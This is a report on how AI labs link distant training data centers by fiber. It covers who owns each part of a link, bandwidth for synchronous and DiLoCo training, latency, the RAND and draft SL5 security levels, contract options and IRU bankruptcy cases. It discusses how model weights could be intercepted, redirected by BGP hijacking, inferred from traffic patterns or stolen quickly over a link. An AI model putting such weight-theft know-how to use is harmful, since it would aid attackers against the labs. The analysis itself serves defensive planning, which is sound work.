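# Links Between AI Training Sites: Dark Fiber or Carrier Service, Foreign Routes and BGP Hijacking

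## How training sites are linked and who owns the parts

A link between AI training sites is a long-distance fiber-optic connection that lets chips in separate data centers work on the same model. The lab developing the model may own very little of the link. Carriers, companies that sell communication capacity over fiber or equipment they control, own or operate many of the cables. Railways, utilities and landlords own land and buildings along the route. The lab's traffic, which sometimes includes complete copies of the model, passes through all of this property, so the link's security depends partly on who owns and works on its parts.

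### Why one training run needs several sites

The main reasons are electricity and space. Yawei Yin, who leads a team of optical engineers at Microsoft, said in a March 2026 talk that a conventional cloud data center draws about 50 to 300 megawatts, while AI clusters are heading for 1 to 5 gigawatts, according to a summary in the trade publication Converge Digest. Power is unevenly spread across the United States, and approval to use it can lag even where it exists. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) estimates 369 megawatts for computing equipment at Microsoft's Wisconsin site now and projects 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Even sites that large may need to be linked to others. In *New Capabilities and Solutions for DCI* (2026), a webinar from the market research firm Cignal AI, a Cisco speaker argued that gigawatt sites bring problems of power reliability, cooling and concentrated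 risk.

During training, each graphics processor (GPU) processes its own slice of the data and calculates how the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the model, should change. Engineers call these results gradients. The GPUs pool their gradients, then all apply the same update. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Azure technology chief Mark Russinovich explains that one slow connection leaves the other GPUs idle until it catches up.

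That waiting limits how far apart the sites can be, though vendors disagree about how much. According to Nokia's *Scale-across networking* (2026), synchronous training, in which every GPU waits for the rest, can limit sites to within hundreds of kilometers of each other. Asynchronous methods require less waiting and could extend the distance to thousands. The Cisco speaker in the Cignal AI webinar said large cloud companies had told him that distance no longer constrains synchronous training. Both firms sell the equipment, and neither offered measurements.

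Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*, an article written partly with GPT-5, lists other things that cross the link: model weights (the parameters), datasets, checkpoints, control traffic and the optimizer state, which is the stored information that steers later updates. These differ a good deal in value to a thief. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the whole model. A stream of weight updates is worth less by itself, but someone who has an earlier copy of the model can add the updates to get the current one. Control traffic is small, and forgery is more of a worry than theft because this traffic carries the instructions that machines run.

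Operators usually run two separate networks: a "back-end" network that carries the exchange among GPUs, and a "front-end" network that brings in training data and serves users. The back end carries much more traffic. An analyst in the Cignal AI webinar estimated that it needs 5 to 20 times as much capacity between sites as a traditional data center link. The two networks may take different paths under different contracts, so securing one does not necessarily secure the other.

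### From one site to the other

Later calculations use a hypothetical 1,100 km link between two sites in the United States. Data leaves a switch in the first building and reaches an encryptor, which scrambles it with a secret key. The encryptor can be a separate box or a function inside other equipment. If the lab encrypts at its own sites with keys the carrier never has (customer-held keys), every machine further along handles only scrambled data, but whoever runs those machines can still measure or stop the traffic.

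Next, a transponder turns the signal into one precisely tuned color of light, called a wavelength, that is strong and clean enough to travel a long distance. According to Nokia, AI and cloud companies increasingly plug a small module that does this directly into the switch. A multiplexer then combines the wavelengths, 64 or more on current equipment, so a single strand of glass carries 50 to 75 terabits per second. Most basic systems use strands in pairs, one to send and one to receive, according to a tutorial on the website of ARIN, the North American registry of internet addresses. The strands lie in a cable with many others, some of which may belong to other customers.

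Light fades as it travels through glass, so long links need amplifiers. Optical Connections (2026), a trade magazine, gives 60 to 100 km as the usual distance between them, and many stand in small huts beside the route. With a hut every 80 km, the example link has 13. Spacing of 100 km would reduce that to 10, and 50 km, the low end of Nokia's range, would raise it to 21. An amplifier strengthens the light without turning it back into data, so it works equally well on encrypted traffic. Some long routes also need a regeneration site, where transponders turn the light back into data and retransmit it. At the far end, a second multiplexer separates the wavelengths, a transponder recovers the bits and an encryptor decrypts them.

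Room in the amplifier huts is scarce, so a lab that wants its own amplifiers along an existing route must first find somewhere to put them. Power is also limited in older huts. The Cisco speaker in the Cignal AI webinar said they have a power budget of 3 kilowatts, compared with 12 for new ones.

| Part | Where it stands | Who may own it |
|---|---|---|
| Encryptor | Training site | Lab; cloud provider that rents the site to the lab; carrier that sells encryption with its service |
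| Transponder and multiplexer | Training site or a carrier's building nearby | Lab, cloud provider or carrier |
| Fiber strands | Cable in a buried duct or on poles | Carrier; another carrier that leases strands to it; cloud provider or lab that built or bought them |
| Amplifiers and regeneration equipment | Huts and larger buildings on the route | Lab, cloud provider or carrier |
| The huts themselves | Roadside plots | Carrier, cloud provider or landlord |
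| The ground | Whole route | Railway, utility, public authority or private landowner |

A lab that signs a contract with one carrier may depend on several of these owners, including companies it has never dealt with. Lumen, one of the largest American carriers, states in its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), that it owns most of its network but leases a substantial portion of its fiber from several other communications companies. It also needs permission from governments, railways, utilities and other landowners to keep equipment on their property, and many of those permissions expire within five to ten years unless renewed. The owners a lab depends on can therefore change during its contract.

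The company that owns a part of the link may not be the one that operates it. Lumen sells dark fiber, which is fiber without transmission equipment that the customer lights itself, but it also manages such networks for some customers. The largest cloud companies now buy whole systems of amplifiers and multiplexers as a managed service, according to the Cignal AI webinar. Under that arrangement, a carrier's staff may run all the equipment between the sites even when the strands serve only one customer.

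Even a customer that runs all its own optics will have outsiders working on the fiber it uses. In his talk, Yin showed fiber damaged by bullets, arrows, rodents, excavators and landslides, and Converge Digest reported him as saying that such failures are inevitable. Someone has to go out, open the cable and splice it, and on leased strands that is often the owner's crew or a contractor.

### Fixed circuits and routed packets

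Everything described so far belongs to the optical layer. A wavelength follows a path that the operator sets by joining particular strands and configuring the optical switches between them. The equipment does not use a destination address to direct the light. To redirect the traffic, someone has to move a fiber or change the settings of a machine on the route.

In the routed layer, which sits on top, data travels in packets, each marked with a destination address. Machines called routers read the address and choose where to send the packet next. Two packets of the same file can take different paths, and the paths can shift within seconds when a cable fails, without the sender or receiver noticing.

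On the public internet, packets cross many independent networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. A network announces a block of addresses to its neighbors, and the neighbors pass the announcement on. A false announcement can therefore draw traffic toward the wrong network.

Whether BGP hijacking can affect a training link depends on which layer of service the lab buys. The analyst in the Cignal AI webinar said that little back-end traffic uses the Internet Protocol, the addressing system behind routed networks. He described these links as "pluggables over OLS, lots of bandwidth, lots of fibers", where OLS stands for open line system, the multiplexers and amplifiers. A BGP hijack cannot redirect traffic on a dedicated circuit of that kind. It could still affect the front-end network, remote management and backup paths,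 any of which a lab may run over routed services even when the main link is private fiber.

### Microsoft's AI WAN

The best-documented link between training sites is the AI Wide Area Network, or AI WAN, which Microsoft built for its Fairwater data centers. The first two, in Wisconsin and Atlanta, are roughly 700 miles (1,130 km) and five states apart, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Launches 'World's First AI Superfactory'*. Atlanta began operating in October 2025. Epoch AI dates the start of the first Wisconsin building to April 2026, so the Wisconsin end was not yet in full operation when Microsoft announced the connected pair in late 2025. The network also connects older Microsoft supercomputers, and the company plans to add more sites.

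Microsoft expects both OpenAI and its own AI teams to use the combined system. Epoch AI lists Microsoft as the owner of the Wisconsin chips and OpenAI as a likely user. If that is right, OpenAI rents the computers from Microsoft and its training traffic travels over Microsoft's cloud backbone, the company's private long-distance network. OpenAI would then have to learn from Microsoft which other companies own or run parts of that network.

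The figure most often given for the network is 120,000 miles of fiber, which is easy to misread because fiber can be measured in route miles or fiber miles. Route miles measure the length of the path, and fiber miles multiply that length by the number of strands. Law Insider's *Fiber Miles definition* quotes a contract in which four fibers over 100 route miles make 400 fiber miles. Converge Digest reported that the carrier Zayo has 224,000 route miles and 32 million fiber miles, an average of about 143 strands per route.

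Microsoft's number must be in fiber miles, the term its technical post *Infinite scale* uses, because route miles would be implausible. Lumen has some 340,000 route miles after decades of acquisitions. The research firm RVA estimates that all providers together need to build 92,000 route miles over five years to keep up with data centers, according to Fierce Network's *Data centers will need 92,000 miles of new fiber*. If Microsoft's number were in route miles, Microsoft alone would have built more than that in one year.

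The length of the network's routes is therefore unknown. A Zayo executive told RCR Wireless that the standard dark fiber order used to be 8 to 12 strands, but that orders for 144 and 432 had begun to arrive. With 12 strands throughout, 120,000 fiber miles would cover 10,000 route miles, but with 432 they would cover only about 280, less than half the distance from Wisconsin to Atlanta.

Microsoft's two accounts also differ on how much of the fiber is new. *Infinite scale* reports "over 120,000 new fiber miles" delivered in a year. *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says some cables are new, while others "were acquired by Microsoft years ago and repurposed." Perhaps "new" in *Infinite scale* means new to the AI network. The difference matters somewhat for security because an old cable has old splices, and other people had access to it for years.

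"Acquired" is also ambiguous. It could mean that Microsoft bought the cable outright, or that it obtained an indefeasible right of use (IRU), a long-term and mostly prepaid right to particular strands that someone else still owns. Microsoft names no carrier in either account, gives no map, and does not say who owns the huts or whether the link is encrypted.

Lumen (2024) announced in July 2024 that Microsoft would get dedicated access to existing fiber in Lumen's network, plus new fiber on existing and new routes, to connect its data centers. Microsoft was to keep control of speeds, routes and redundancy, according to Fierce Network's *Network is the new scarce resource and that’s good news for Lumen*, though Lumen would not say how many data centers were involved. Yin's speaker biography, Optica's *Yawei Yin*, credits his team at Microsoft with designing, deploying and operating the optical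 network for Azure and for AI. It seems likely that Microsoft runs at least a large part of the optics itself and that some of its fiber between data centers lies in a carrier's cables. Neither company has confirmed that the Lumen fiber is part of the AI WAN.

Microsoft has a fair reason for keeping quiet, because a published route map would help an attacker as well. A buyer needs the same facts all the same, in confidence if necessary, and has four things to settle before signing:

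- Who can touch the link. This includes the staff who run the optics, the crews who repair the cable and any landlord with a key to a hut.
- Whom a government can order to intercept it, which may include companies other than the one that signed the contract.
- Which countries it crosses, counting those that only a backup path enters.
- Whether outsiders can redirect it from a distance, as they sometimes can on the public internet.

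## Deciding what the link must carry and withstand

How much capacity a link needs depends mostly on how the lab trains its model, and that capacity narrows the choice of link. A lab that needs tens of terabits per second will want whole strands of fiber, whether it runs the optics itself or hires a carrier to run them. A lab that needs a few hundred gigabits per second can rent a single wavelength or even use the public internet. The lab also has to decide which attackers the link should withstand. It is not clear that any long-distance link can withstand the most capable states.

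### How often the sites exchange updates

In ordinary synchronous training, the sites pool their gradients at every step, so a full update has to cross the link every few seconds. DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a method from Google researchers, makes these exchanges much less frequent. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then calculates how much its weights have changed. The sites average these changes, use the average to update a shared copy, and continue training from that copy. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and sends them in turn, which replaces occasional bursts of traffic with a steady flow.

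Suppose a model has N parameters, each value takes b bits, and two sites exchange a full update every H steps of t seconds each. Each site then sends an average of N × b / (H × t) bits per second. With eight sites in a ring, each sends 1.75 times as much.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, calculated the capacity that two sites would need to train a model with 5 billion parameters, with one-second steps and the chips busy 95% of the time. Synchronizing at every step took 198 Gb/s. Their version of DiLoCo, which sends one of 24 fragments at each step, took 3.3 Gb/s, or 0.84 Gb/s when they compressed each value from 16 bits to 4. Multiplying by 200 gives rough figures for a trillion parameters:

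| Training method | One-second steps | Five-second steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full update at every step | 40 Tb/s | 8 Tb/s |
| DiLoCo, 16 bits per value | 660 Gb/s | 130 Gb/s |
| DiLoCo, 4 bits per value | 170 Gb/s | 34 Gb/s |

A model that large would probably take several seconds per step, so the right-hand column is the better guide. Even at that pace, synchronizing at every step needs 20 wavelengths of 400 Gb/s. DiLoCo fits on one wavelength at 16 bits, and at 4 bits it would fit on a 100 Gb/s internet connection. That makes IP transit, a service that forwards packets across the public internet, an option. Pluralis, which develops software for decentralized training, has trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model over the internet on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs. A lab that chooses IP transit saves money on capacity but exposes its training traffic to BGP hijacking.

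The link needs capacity for more than the average traffic, though. A site that has been offline for too long needs a fresh copy of the weights and the optimizer state, together about three times the size of the parameters. The design allows 24 steps for this transfer. With a trillion parameters and five-second steps, it would take another 400 Gb/s on top of the regular traffic, so a 400 Gb/s wavelength would be too small even if it were ample for the regular traffic alone. Instead of adding capacity, the lab could accept a pause whenever a site rejoins.

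The evidence for DiLoCo comes from much smaller models. Douillard and colleagues matched the quality of ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters. Compressing updates to 4 bits raised the error of a 2-billion-parameter model by only 0.09%, but compressing them to 2 bits raised it by 32%. They also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips spread across the United States, about as fast as in a single data center. Ordinary training over the same connections was more than ten times slower. They call that comparison somewhat contrived, because a large project would reserve extra bandwidth and they had not.

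### Capacity on the example link

Suppose the two sites on the 1,100 km example link train a trillion-parameter model. A full update at 16 bits per value is 16 terabits, or 2 terabytes. The table compares one 400 Gb/s wavelength with 50 of them, which together carry 20 Tb/s.

| What crosses the link | Size | At 400 Gb/s | At 20 Tb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update at 4 bits per value | 4 Tbit | 10 s | 0.2 s |
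| Update at 16 bits per value | 16 Tbit | 40 s | 0.8 s |
| Complete weights at 16 bits | 16 Tbit | 40 s | 0.8 s |
| Weights and optimizer state for a returning site | 48 Tbit | 120 s | 2.4 s |

A full 16-bit update is the same size as a full copy of the weights, so a link can move either one equally fast. Someone who gains control of the right machine at one site could send the whole model out over the larger link in under a second. On the smaller link, the lab would have 40 seconds to notice. Compressing the updates would slow the theft only if the lab also bought less capacity.

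Theft may also be hard to distinguish from normal traffic. In the design by Douillard and colleagues, each group of chips sends pieces of its weights to a central synchronizer and gets updated pieces back. If the synchronizer is at another site, normal traffic on the link includes a complete set of weights every 24 steps.

### How distance and link quality affect training

Light takes about 5.5 milliseconds to travel 1,100 km through ordinary fiber. How much this delay slows training depends on how often the chips have to wait for data from the other site.

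In *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) found that distance between sites can greatly slow training. They work for Corning, which makes optical fiber, and simulated two data centers 0.3 to 1,000 km apart training GPT-3 models on up to 8,192 GPUs. Below 10 km, the GPUs could do almost all of their communicating while they computed. At 1,000 km, training the larger model on Nvidia H100 chips took about 26 times as long as at 0.3 km. On the older A100 it took about 4 times as long, because slower chips spend more time computing and can do more of their communicating during that time. Hollow-core fiber, in which light travels mostly through air, reduced the H100 slowdown to about 17 times. The researchers concluded that the best distance was 10 to 100 km.

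In a smaller simulation with 256 GPUs, doubling the link's bandwidth from 800 Gb/s to 1.6 Tb/s improved the overlap between computation and communication by at most 0.66%.

These results look bad for a link of 1,100 km, but they depend on how the software divides the traffic. The time to deliver a message is its size divided by the bandwidth, plus the distance divided by the speed of light in the fiber. A 100-megabyte message takes 1 millisecond to send at 800 Gb/s and then 5.5 milliseconds to arrive. If the GPUs exchange updates layer by layer and wait for each exchange, as in the simulation, the delays add up and more bandwidth can't remove them. If a site sends its whole update in one stream, the 5.5 milliseconds adds less than 1% to a transfer of 0.8 seconds.

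The simulation also ran the GPUs at their theoretical top speed, which real training does not reach. That left less computing time to hide the delay, so the simulation probably exaggerated the penalty. Microsoft built its network between Wisconsin and Atlanta for training despite the distance. The 26-fold figure does not rule out long links, but it gives a buyer good reason to ask the training team how it splits up the exchange.

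*GeoPipe* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on real hardware, with 64 Huawei Ascend chips at three sites and 3.2 Tb/s between the sites over 120 km. The researchers split the model by layers, a method called pipeline parallelism. Each group of chips computes its own layers, passes the intermediate results to the next group and later receives gradients back. A slow link leaves chips idle, so the researchers let the earlier groups run ahead on more batches of data, which takes extra memory. Compared with a standard schedule, this cut the share of time that chips sat idle by up to 78.91% and the time per iteration by about 9.1%.

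The experiment was too small and covered too short a distance to settle much about the example link, but it shows how training software can depend on the type of service. The scheduler relied on a network with a fixed delay and no lost packets, which a dedicated circuit can provide but IP transit cannot guarantee. Pipeline parallelism also changes what a spy could collect, because the long link carries intermediate results instead of updates to the whole model, and no site needs to hold all the layers. The intermediate results may still reveal something about the training data.

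Carriers usually design long links to be up 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) tested whether training needs that much uptime, using a simulated 1,000 km link and DiLoCo-style updates. In the main experiment, missing 2% of the exchanges raised the final error by 0.8%, which was within the margin of error. Two percent of a year is about a week. Sending 5 bits per value instead of 16 tripled the number of updates a wavelength could carry, while relaxing the availability target added only another 6%.

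If large models are as tolerant of missed exchanges, a lab could do without some backup paths, and each path it drops means fewer companies and places to check. But Reddy measured this tolerance in simulation, on a model with only 22,000 parameters. A single week-long cut could also do more harm than the same downtime spread over short interruptions. When sites missed more than a fifth of the exchanges, long outages raised the error by 15.9% and short ones by 6.7%.

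The same experiments suggest that accuracy matters more than uptime for a few of the bits. To save space, Reddy's format stores one shared scale for every 32 values. When one in a million of the bits in these scales arrived wrong, the training run of a 70-million-parameter language model failed. Reddy tested random errors, but deliberate changes could presumably do the same damage. The receiving equipment therefore needs to detect and discard altered data.

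### What customer-held keys settle

If the customer holds the encryption keys, carrier staff who copy the light signal get only ciphertext, the scrambled form of the weights, updates, training data and control traffic. Authenticated encryption adds a check value that only a key holder can compute, so staff also can't alter a command or an update without the receiver noticing. In 2013, the Washington Post reported from documents leaked by Edward Snowden that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had tapped the links between Google's data centers and between Yahoo's.

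The arrangement works only if the carrier cannot get the keys, and a carrier that supplies the encryption may be able to. A lab that rents its sites from a cloud provider should also ask who controls the encryptors there. Even if the lab controls both the keys and the encryptors, four problems remain.

Anyone who controls an amplifier or can reach the cable can stop the traffic, even if it is encrypted. If every training step needs both sites, an outage halts the whole run, but with the decoupled version of DiLoCo, each site can keep training for a while and catch up later.

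An observer may be able to tell from the volume and timing of traffic when a run starts, how often the sites synchronize and when one of them fails. Regular bursts of 16 terabits would suggest a model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each, or four trillion at 4 bits each. The lab can hide the pattern by padding the traffic with dummy data to a constant rate, which costs little on a dedicated circuit because the lab already pays for the capacity.

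Someone can record the encrypted traffic and wait for the keys to leak or for a way to break the encryption. A full day at 20 Tb/s is 216 petabytes, which is hard to store and even harder to carry away from an amplifier hut. A day at 34 Gb/s is only about 370 terabytes, so training methods that communicate less make it easier to record everything. A thief may not need the full recording, since one copy of the weights is 2 terabytes. But models lose value as better ones appear, so a recording that takes ten years to decrypt may be worth little by then.

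**Flaws in the encryptors or in key handling**, such as a firmware bug, a weak random number generator or a careless administrator's mistake, can expose the content to anyone with access to the line. The carrier then matters again, because its staff and equipment have that access.

Customer-held keys therefore reduce how much a lab has to trust its carrier, but the choice of carrier still affects how reliable the link is and what happens if the encryption fails. How much effort to put into reducing these risks depends on the attacker.

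### Which attackers to plan for

The usual security scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organization RAND. The report defines five security levels by the attackers that a system at each level can probably stop, and lists example measures for each level, some of which concern links.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures that bear on a link |
|---|---|---|
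| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Best-effort encryption of the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | No weights over public or unencrypted channels |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Suppliers as secure as the lab itself; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
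| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use; eight independent layers |

Read literally, the SL2 measure rules out sending weights over the public internet, even with encryption. That would exclude IP transit for a lab whose training method sends weights between sites. At SL3 and above, the lab also has to consider the carrier as a supplier and its employees as possible insiders.

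The levels describe whole systems. RAND warns that extra protection against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere, so there is little point in buying an SL4 link for two SL2 sites. In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart guessed that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. She stressed that this was her own estimate, and it is now a year and a half old.

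In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible for the time being. But RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that operators can now use proven technologies to build SL5 facilities for running already trained models, as long as they accept limited connectivity, fixed software and tight restrictions on physical access. Training across several sites is harder to protect because it needs more connectivity than these designs allow.

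### The draft SL5 standard

The most detailed proposal for SL5 is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that Thiergart co-leads. Version 0.1, published in March 2026, is a preliminary draft that binds no one, although security staff from several leading labs contributed to it. The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, knowledge well ahead of the public state of the art, and a state's infrastructure.

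The draft puts the lab's most sensitive work on an "SL5 Network" with no connection to outside networks. The network can include several sites joined by encrypted links, and each link needs at least two encryptors in series, from different manufacturers. The second encrypts the output of the first, so an attacker who breaks one must still break the other. Two encryptors from the same company might share a flaw in their firmware, hardware or key management that would let an attacker break both.

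Each encryptor must also contain a cryptographic module validated at Level 3 or higher of FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for such modules. Level 3, the second highest of four, includes protection against physical tampering. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether Level 3 is enough against this attacker. They suggest that encryptors with the NSA's stricter Type 1 certification may be preferable if the government is willing to help.

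The number of encryptors these rules require depends heavily on the training method. If one encryptor handles 400 Gb/s, a 20 Tb/s link needs 50 pairs at each end, or 200 devices, while a single wavelength needs four. Under a strict design, a failed encryptor blocks traffic rather than letting it through unencrypted, so every added device can also interrupt training. The draft also leaves open how to provide backups for such encryptors.

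All of this applies to the general SL5 Network, but the rules for the model weights are much stricter. Any system that works directly with the weights, including one that trains them, must be inside a "weight enclave", an isolated part of the network that runs only approved code. Each enclave must fit within a single facility, and no direct network link may connect two enclaves. Hardware at the boundary limits how fast data can leave. Data too large to send at that rate must travel on encrypted physical media, such as a drive carried by a courier.

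Enclave traffic that leaves the secure area, even if encrypted, also needs a protected distribution system, which means hardened conduit with alarms. This is feasible between neighboring buildings but seems impractical along 1,100 km of a carrier's cable.

The speed limit is the main obstacle for distributed training. It is meant to make theft take too long even if every other defense fails, but Thiergart and colleagues have not yet settled on a number. For the trillion-parameter model, stealing a 16-bit copy would take a year at a limit of about 0.5 megabits per second, but sending a single 4-bit update would take three months. A limit high enough for normal training would allow the weights to be stolen in minutes or less. Nor would a limit protect algorithmic insights, the technical ideas behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* says a person can pass on some of these in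 a brief conversation.

The ban on direct links between enclaves reflects Thiergart and colleagues' uncertainty about whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against a state, even with several validated encryptors in series. They ask for evidence either way. If no one can, they write, the need for physical media would "significantly constrain or preclude geographically distributed training."

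A lab in that position could keep each training run at one site, but then it would face the shortage of power and space that led it to link sites. It could also send drives by van. A full update of 2 terabytes fits on one drive, and a van could cover 1,100 km in about 12 hours, but the long wait between exchanges would be a problem. With five-second steps and one delivery a day, each site would train alone for 17,280 steps, 720 times the interval that Douillard and colleagues used. Their results give no reason to think that the copies would still combine well after so long apart. Thiergart and colleagues offer daily exchanges by physical media as a speculative idea for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at tasks.

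## Choosing between dark fiber, managed fiber, wavelengths and IP transit

A lab can get a long-distance link in six ways, from building its own cable to sending packets over the public internet. The more of the link it controls, the longer it usually waits and the more specialist staff it needs. Most labs will choose between wavelengths, which cost least at low capacity, and managed fiber, which costs least at high capacity. Dark fiber makes sense mainly for companies that already run optical networks, and a smaller lab may not find any for sale.

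### The six options

| Option | Who owns the glass | Who runs the optics | Pricing | Time to get it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a cable | Lab | Lab or its contractor | Construction, then upkeep | Usually years | Losing the right to use the land |
| Dark fiber | Carrier, though an IRU gives the lab many of an owner's rights | Lab | By distance; mostly upfront for an IRU, monthly for a lease | Months if strands and hut space are free, years if not | End of the term, often 15 years or more for an IRU and less for a lease |
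| Managed fiber | Carrier | Carrier | By distance, plus equipment and a management fee | Similar to dark fiber | End of the fiber or management contract |
| Wavelength service | Carrier | Carrier | By capacity | As little as 20 days on some routes | End of the service contract |
| Cloud backbone | Cloud provider or its carriers | Cloud provider or its carriers | Part of the rental contract, or by volume of data | Often available with the sites | End of the rental contract |
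| IP transit | Many networks | Many networks | By capacity, monthly | Days or weeks if the building already has a connection | End of the service contract |

Carriers rarely publish delivery times, so apart from the 20 days, these times are rough estimates.

A lab that builds its own cable chooses the cable's route and who repairs it, but the cable still crosses other people's land. Even carriers seldom build long routes. According to Fierce Network's *Verizon touts $1B deal with Google to connect AI data centers* (2026), Lumen's new route from Seattle to Minneapolis is the company's first major one in decades. Pulling a new cable through an existing duct avoids most of the digging, but the lab then depends on the duct's owner for access.

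With dark fiber, the lab gets strands that are usually already in the ground. It installs and runs its own transponders, multiplexers and amplifiers, while the carrier still repairs the cable. Buyers mainly compare offers by price per fiber per mile, according to the National Law Review. An IRU customer often pays half the fee at signing and half on accepting the fiber, plus a yearly maintenance charge. A lease is paid monthly and runs for up to five years, often with an option to renew, though some cost models use leases for any term shorter than 15 years. Either way, the price of the strands doesn't depend on how much data the lab sends, so the lab pays only for the extra equipment when it adds capacity.

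Managed fiber uses the same kind of dedicated strands, but the carrier installs and runs the optics. In Lumen's version, the customer buys the equipment, at once or in installments, so a lab can own every amplifier on the route while the carrier operates them. The customer also pays a monthly fee that rises with the number of sites and huts. The example link would have two end sites and 13 huts, or 15 in total.

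A carrier that sells wavelengths owns all the equipment between the two ends and divides each strand's capacity among several customers. It typically charges in steps of 400 Gb/s, charges less per wavelength on larger orders, and pays to replace aging equipment. Lumen's *The economics of optical connectivity for AI data center interconnects* advertises a 20-day commitment between qualifying pairs of sites. A wavelength has no routers in its path, so its delay is as steady as that of dark fiber on the same route. Carriers also sell Ethernet circuits, whose delay varies because they send packets through shared switches.

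A lab that rents its training sites from a cloud provider may not have to arrange a link at all, but cloud providers often charge by the gigabyte for moving data between regions. At a hypothetical one cent per gigabyte, sending 400 Gb/s around the clock would cost about $43,000 a day, and 20 Tb/s would cost about $2.2 million a day. A lab that trains across regions therefore needs a fixed price in its rental contract. It also loses the link if it moves to another provider.

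IP transit gives the lab the least control. The lab pays one carrier, but that carrier may hand the packets to other networks that have no contract with the lab. The service is easy to start and cancel, but the lab can train a large model over it only with a method such as DiLoCo.

### What an IRU holder owns

Companies often say they own fiber when they have an indefeasible right of use (IRU), which gives them exclusive use of particular strands. The carrier usually still owns the cable around the strands, the duct and the huts, and remains responsible for repairs. It can sell the neighboring strands to anyone, and its crews decide when to open the cable.

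Hut space can be the weak point, because long strands are useless without the amplifiers housed there. Carriers generally charge separately for space and power in the huts throughout the contract. If a lab prepays for 20 years of fiber but secures hut space for only five, the carrier could raise the rent sharply in year six, and the lab would have to pay or abandon fiber it has already bought. The fiber and hut contracts should run for the same period.

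The seller may also hold the strands under an IRU or lease from another company, as Lumen does for a substantial part of its network. The lab's rights probably cannot outlast the seller's, so the lab should ask when the seller's rights expire.

### If the seller goes bankrupt

An IRU can outlive the company that sold it. United States bankruptcy law lets a bankrupt company reject executory contracts, which are contracts that both sides still have to perform. The other side can claim damages but often recovers only part of them. A customer that has prepaid for 20 years therefore wants a court to treat its IRU as property, which the seller's bankruptcy should not take away.

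The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Magic Words to Preserve an Interest in an IRU?* (2014), knew of only one court that had done so, in *WorldCom, Inc. v. PPL Prism, LLC* (2006). In June 2002, the telephone company MCI WorldCom agreed to buy a 20-year IRU in six fibers around Baltimore from Cambrian Communications. WorldCom paid $575,000 for the IRU and $216,000 for maintenance. Cambrian filed for bankruptcy the day after the money arrived.

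Cambrian then sold nearly all its assets, including the fibers, to PPL Prism. The two companies agreed that Cambrian would try to reject the IRU or get MCI to pay extra to keep it, and that they would split any extra payment evenly. MCI refused to pay. Bankruptcy judge Arthur Gonzalez ruled that MCI could reach and use the fibers, even though PPL had never agreed to the IRU.

The contract's wording helped MCI by making it the "absolute owner" of its interest, with exclusive possession and control of identified fibers. It also treated MCI as the owner for tax and accounting purposes and required it to supply its own equipment. Davis Wright Tremaine considers such wording helpful but no guarantee, and Gonzalez stressed that he was not deciding the legal nature of all IRUs. MCI had also told the court handling Cambrian's sale that it would object if the sale harmed its IRU, and that court's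 order preserved its rights. A customer that did not respond to the sale in time might have done worse.

Even so, MCI lost part of what it had paid for. Cambrian got out of the maintenance agreement, leaving MCI with an unsecured claim, which bankrupt companies often pay only in part. Gonzalez's ruling also came more than three years after MCI had paid, and in the meantime MCI bought rights to six more fibers from PPL. A lab cannot delay a training run that long, so even with a strong IRU it needs a second path and someone else who can repair the first.

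A bankrupt fiber owner can have the choice of whether to keep a lease, even if the customer objects. Hardin's *Opinion After Trial on Motion to Assume* describes how the fiber company AboveNet, while reorganizing in bankruptcy, asked to keep a dark fiber lease with its customer SBC Telecom. SBC fought the request through two trials, and one of the disputes was whether it had to lease 40,000 fiber miles. A wavelength customer has no strands to claim, so its position is probably weaker than an IRU holder's, but it has usually prepaid much less.

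### Different owners, same trench

Buying fiber from two companies does not guarantee two separate routes. Digging is expensive, so carriers often put their cables in the same duct. When Qwest built a route along the coast from Los Angeles to San Francisco, for example, AT&T, Sprint, MCI and WilTel bought or leased parts of it and pulled cables through them.

Durairajan, Barford and colleagues (2015), in *InterTubes*, measured how common this was. They collected network maps from 20 large internet providers and checked them against public records such as construction permits, environmental studies and IRU contracts. The resulting map of long-distance fiber in the United States had 542 conduits, their term for ducts or trenches:

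| Providers in the conduit | Share of the 542 conduits |
|---|---|
| At least 2 | 89.67% |
| At least 3 | 63.28% |
| At least 4 | 53.50% |
| More than 17 of the 20 | 2.2% (12 conduits) |

The conduits with 19 providers included those from Salt Lake City to Denver and from Philadelphia to New York.

Two parts of the method may have exaggerated how much providers share conduits. The map included links shorter than 30 miles between small towns only if at least two providers used them, so it omits unshared ones. Where a provider's map gave only the endpoints, Durairajan and colleagues first placed the fiber along the nearest known road or railway, then looked for records to confirm or correct the route. Some conduits counted as shared may therefore be separate ones along the same road, although one digging accident could still cut both.

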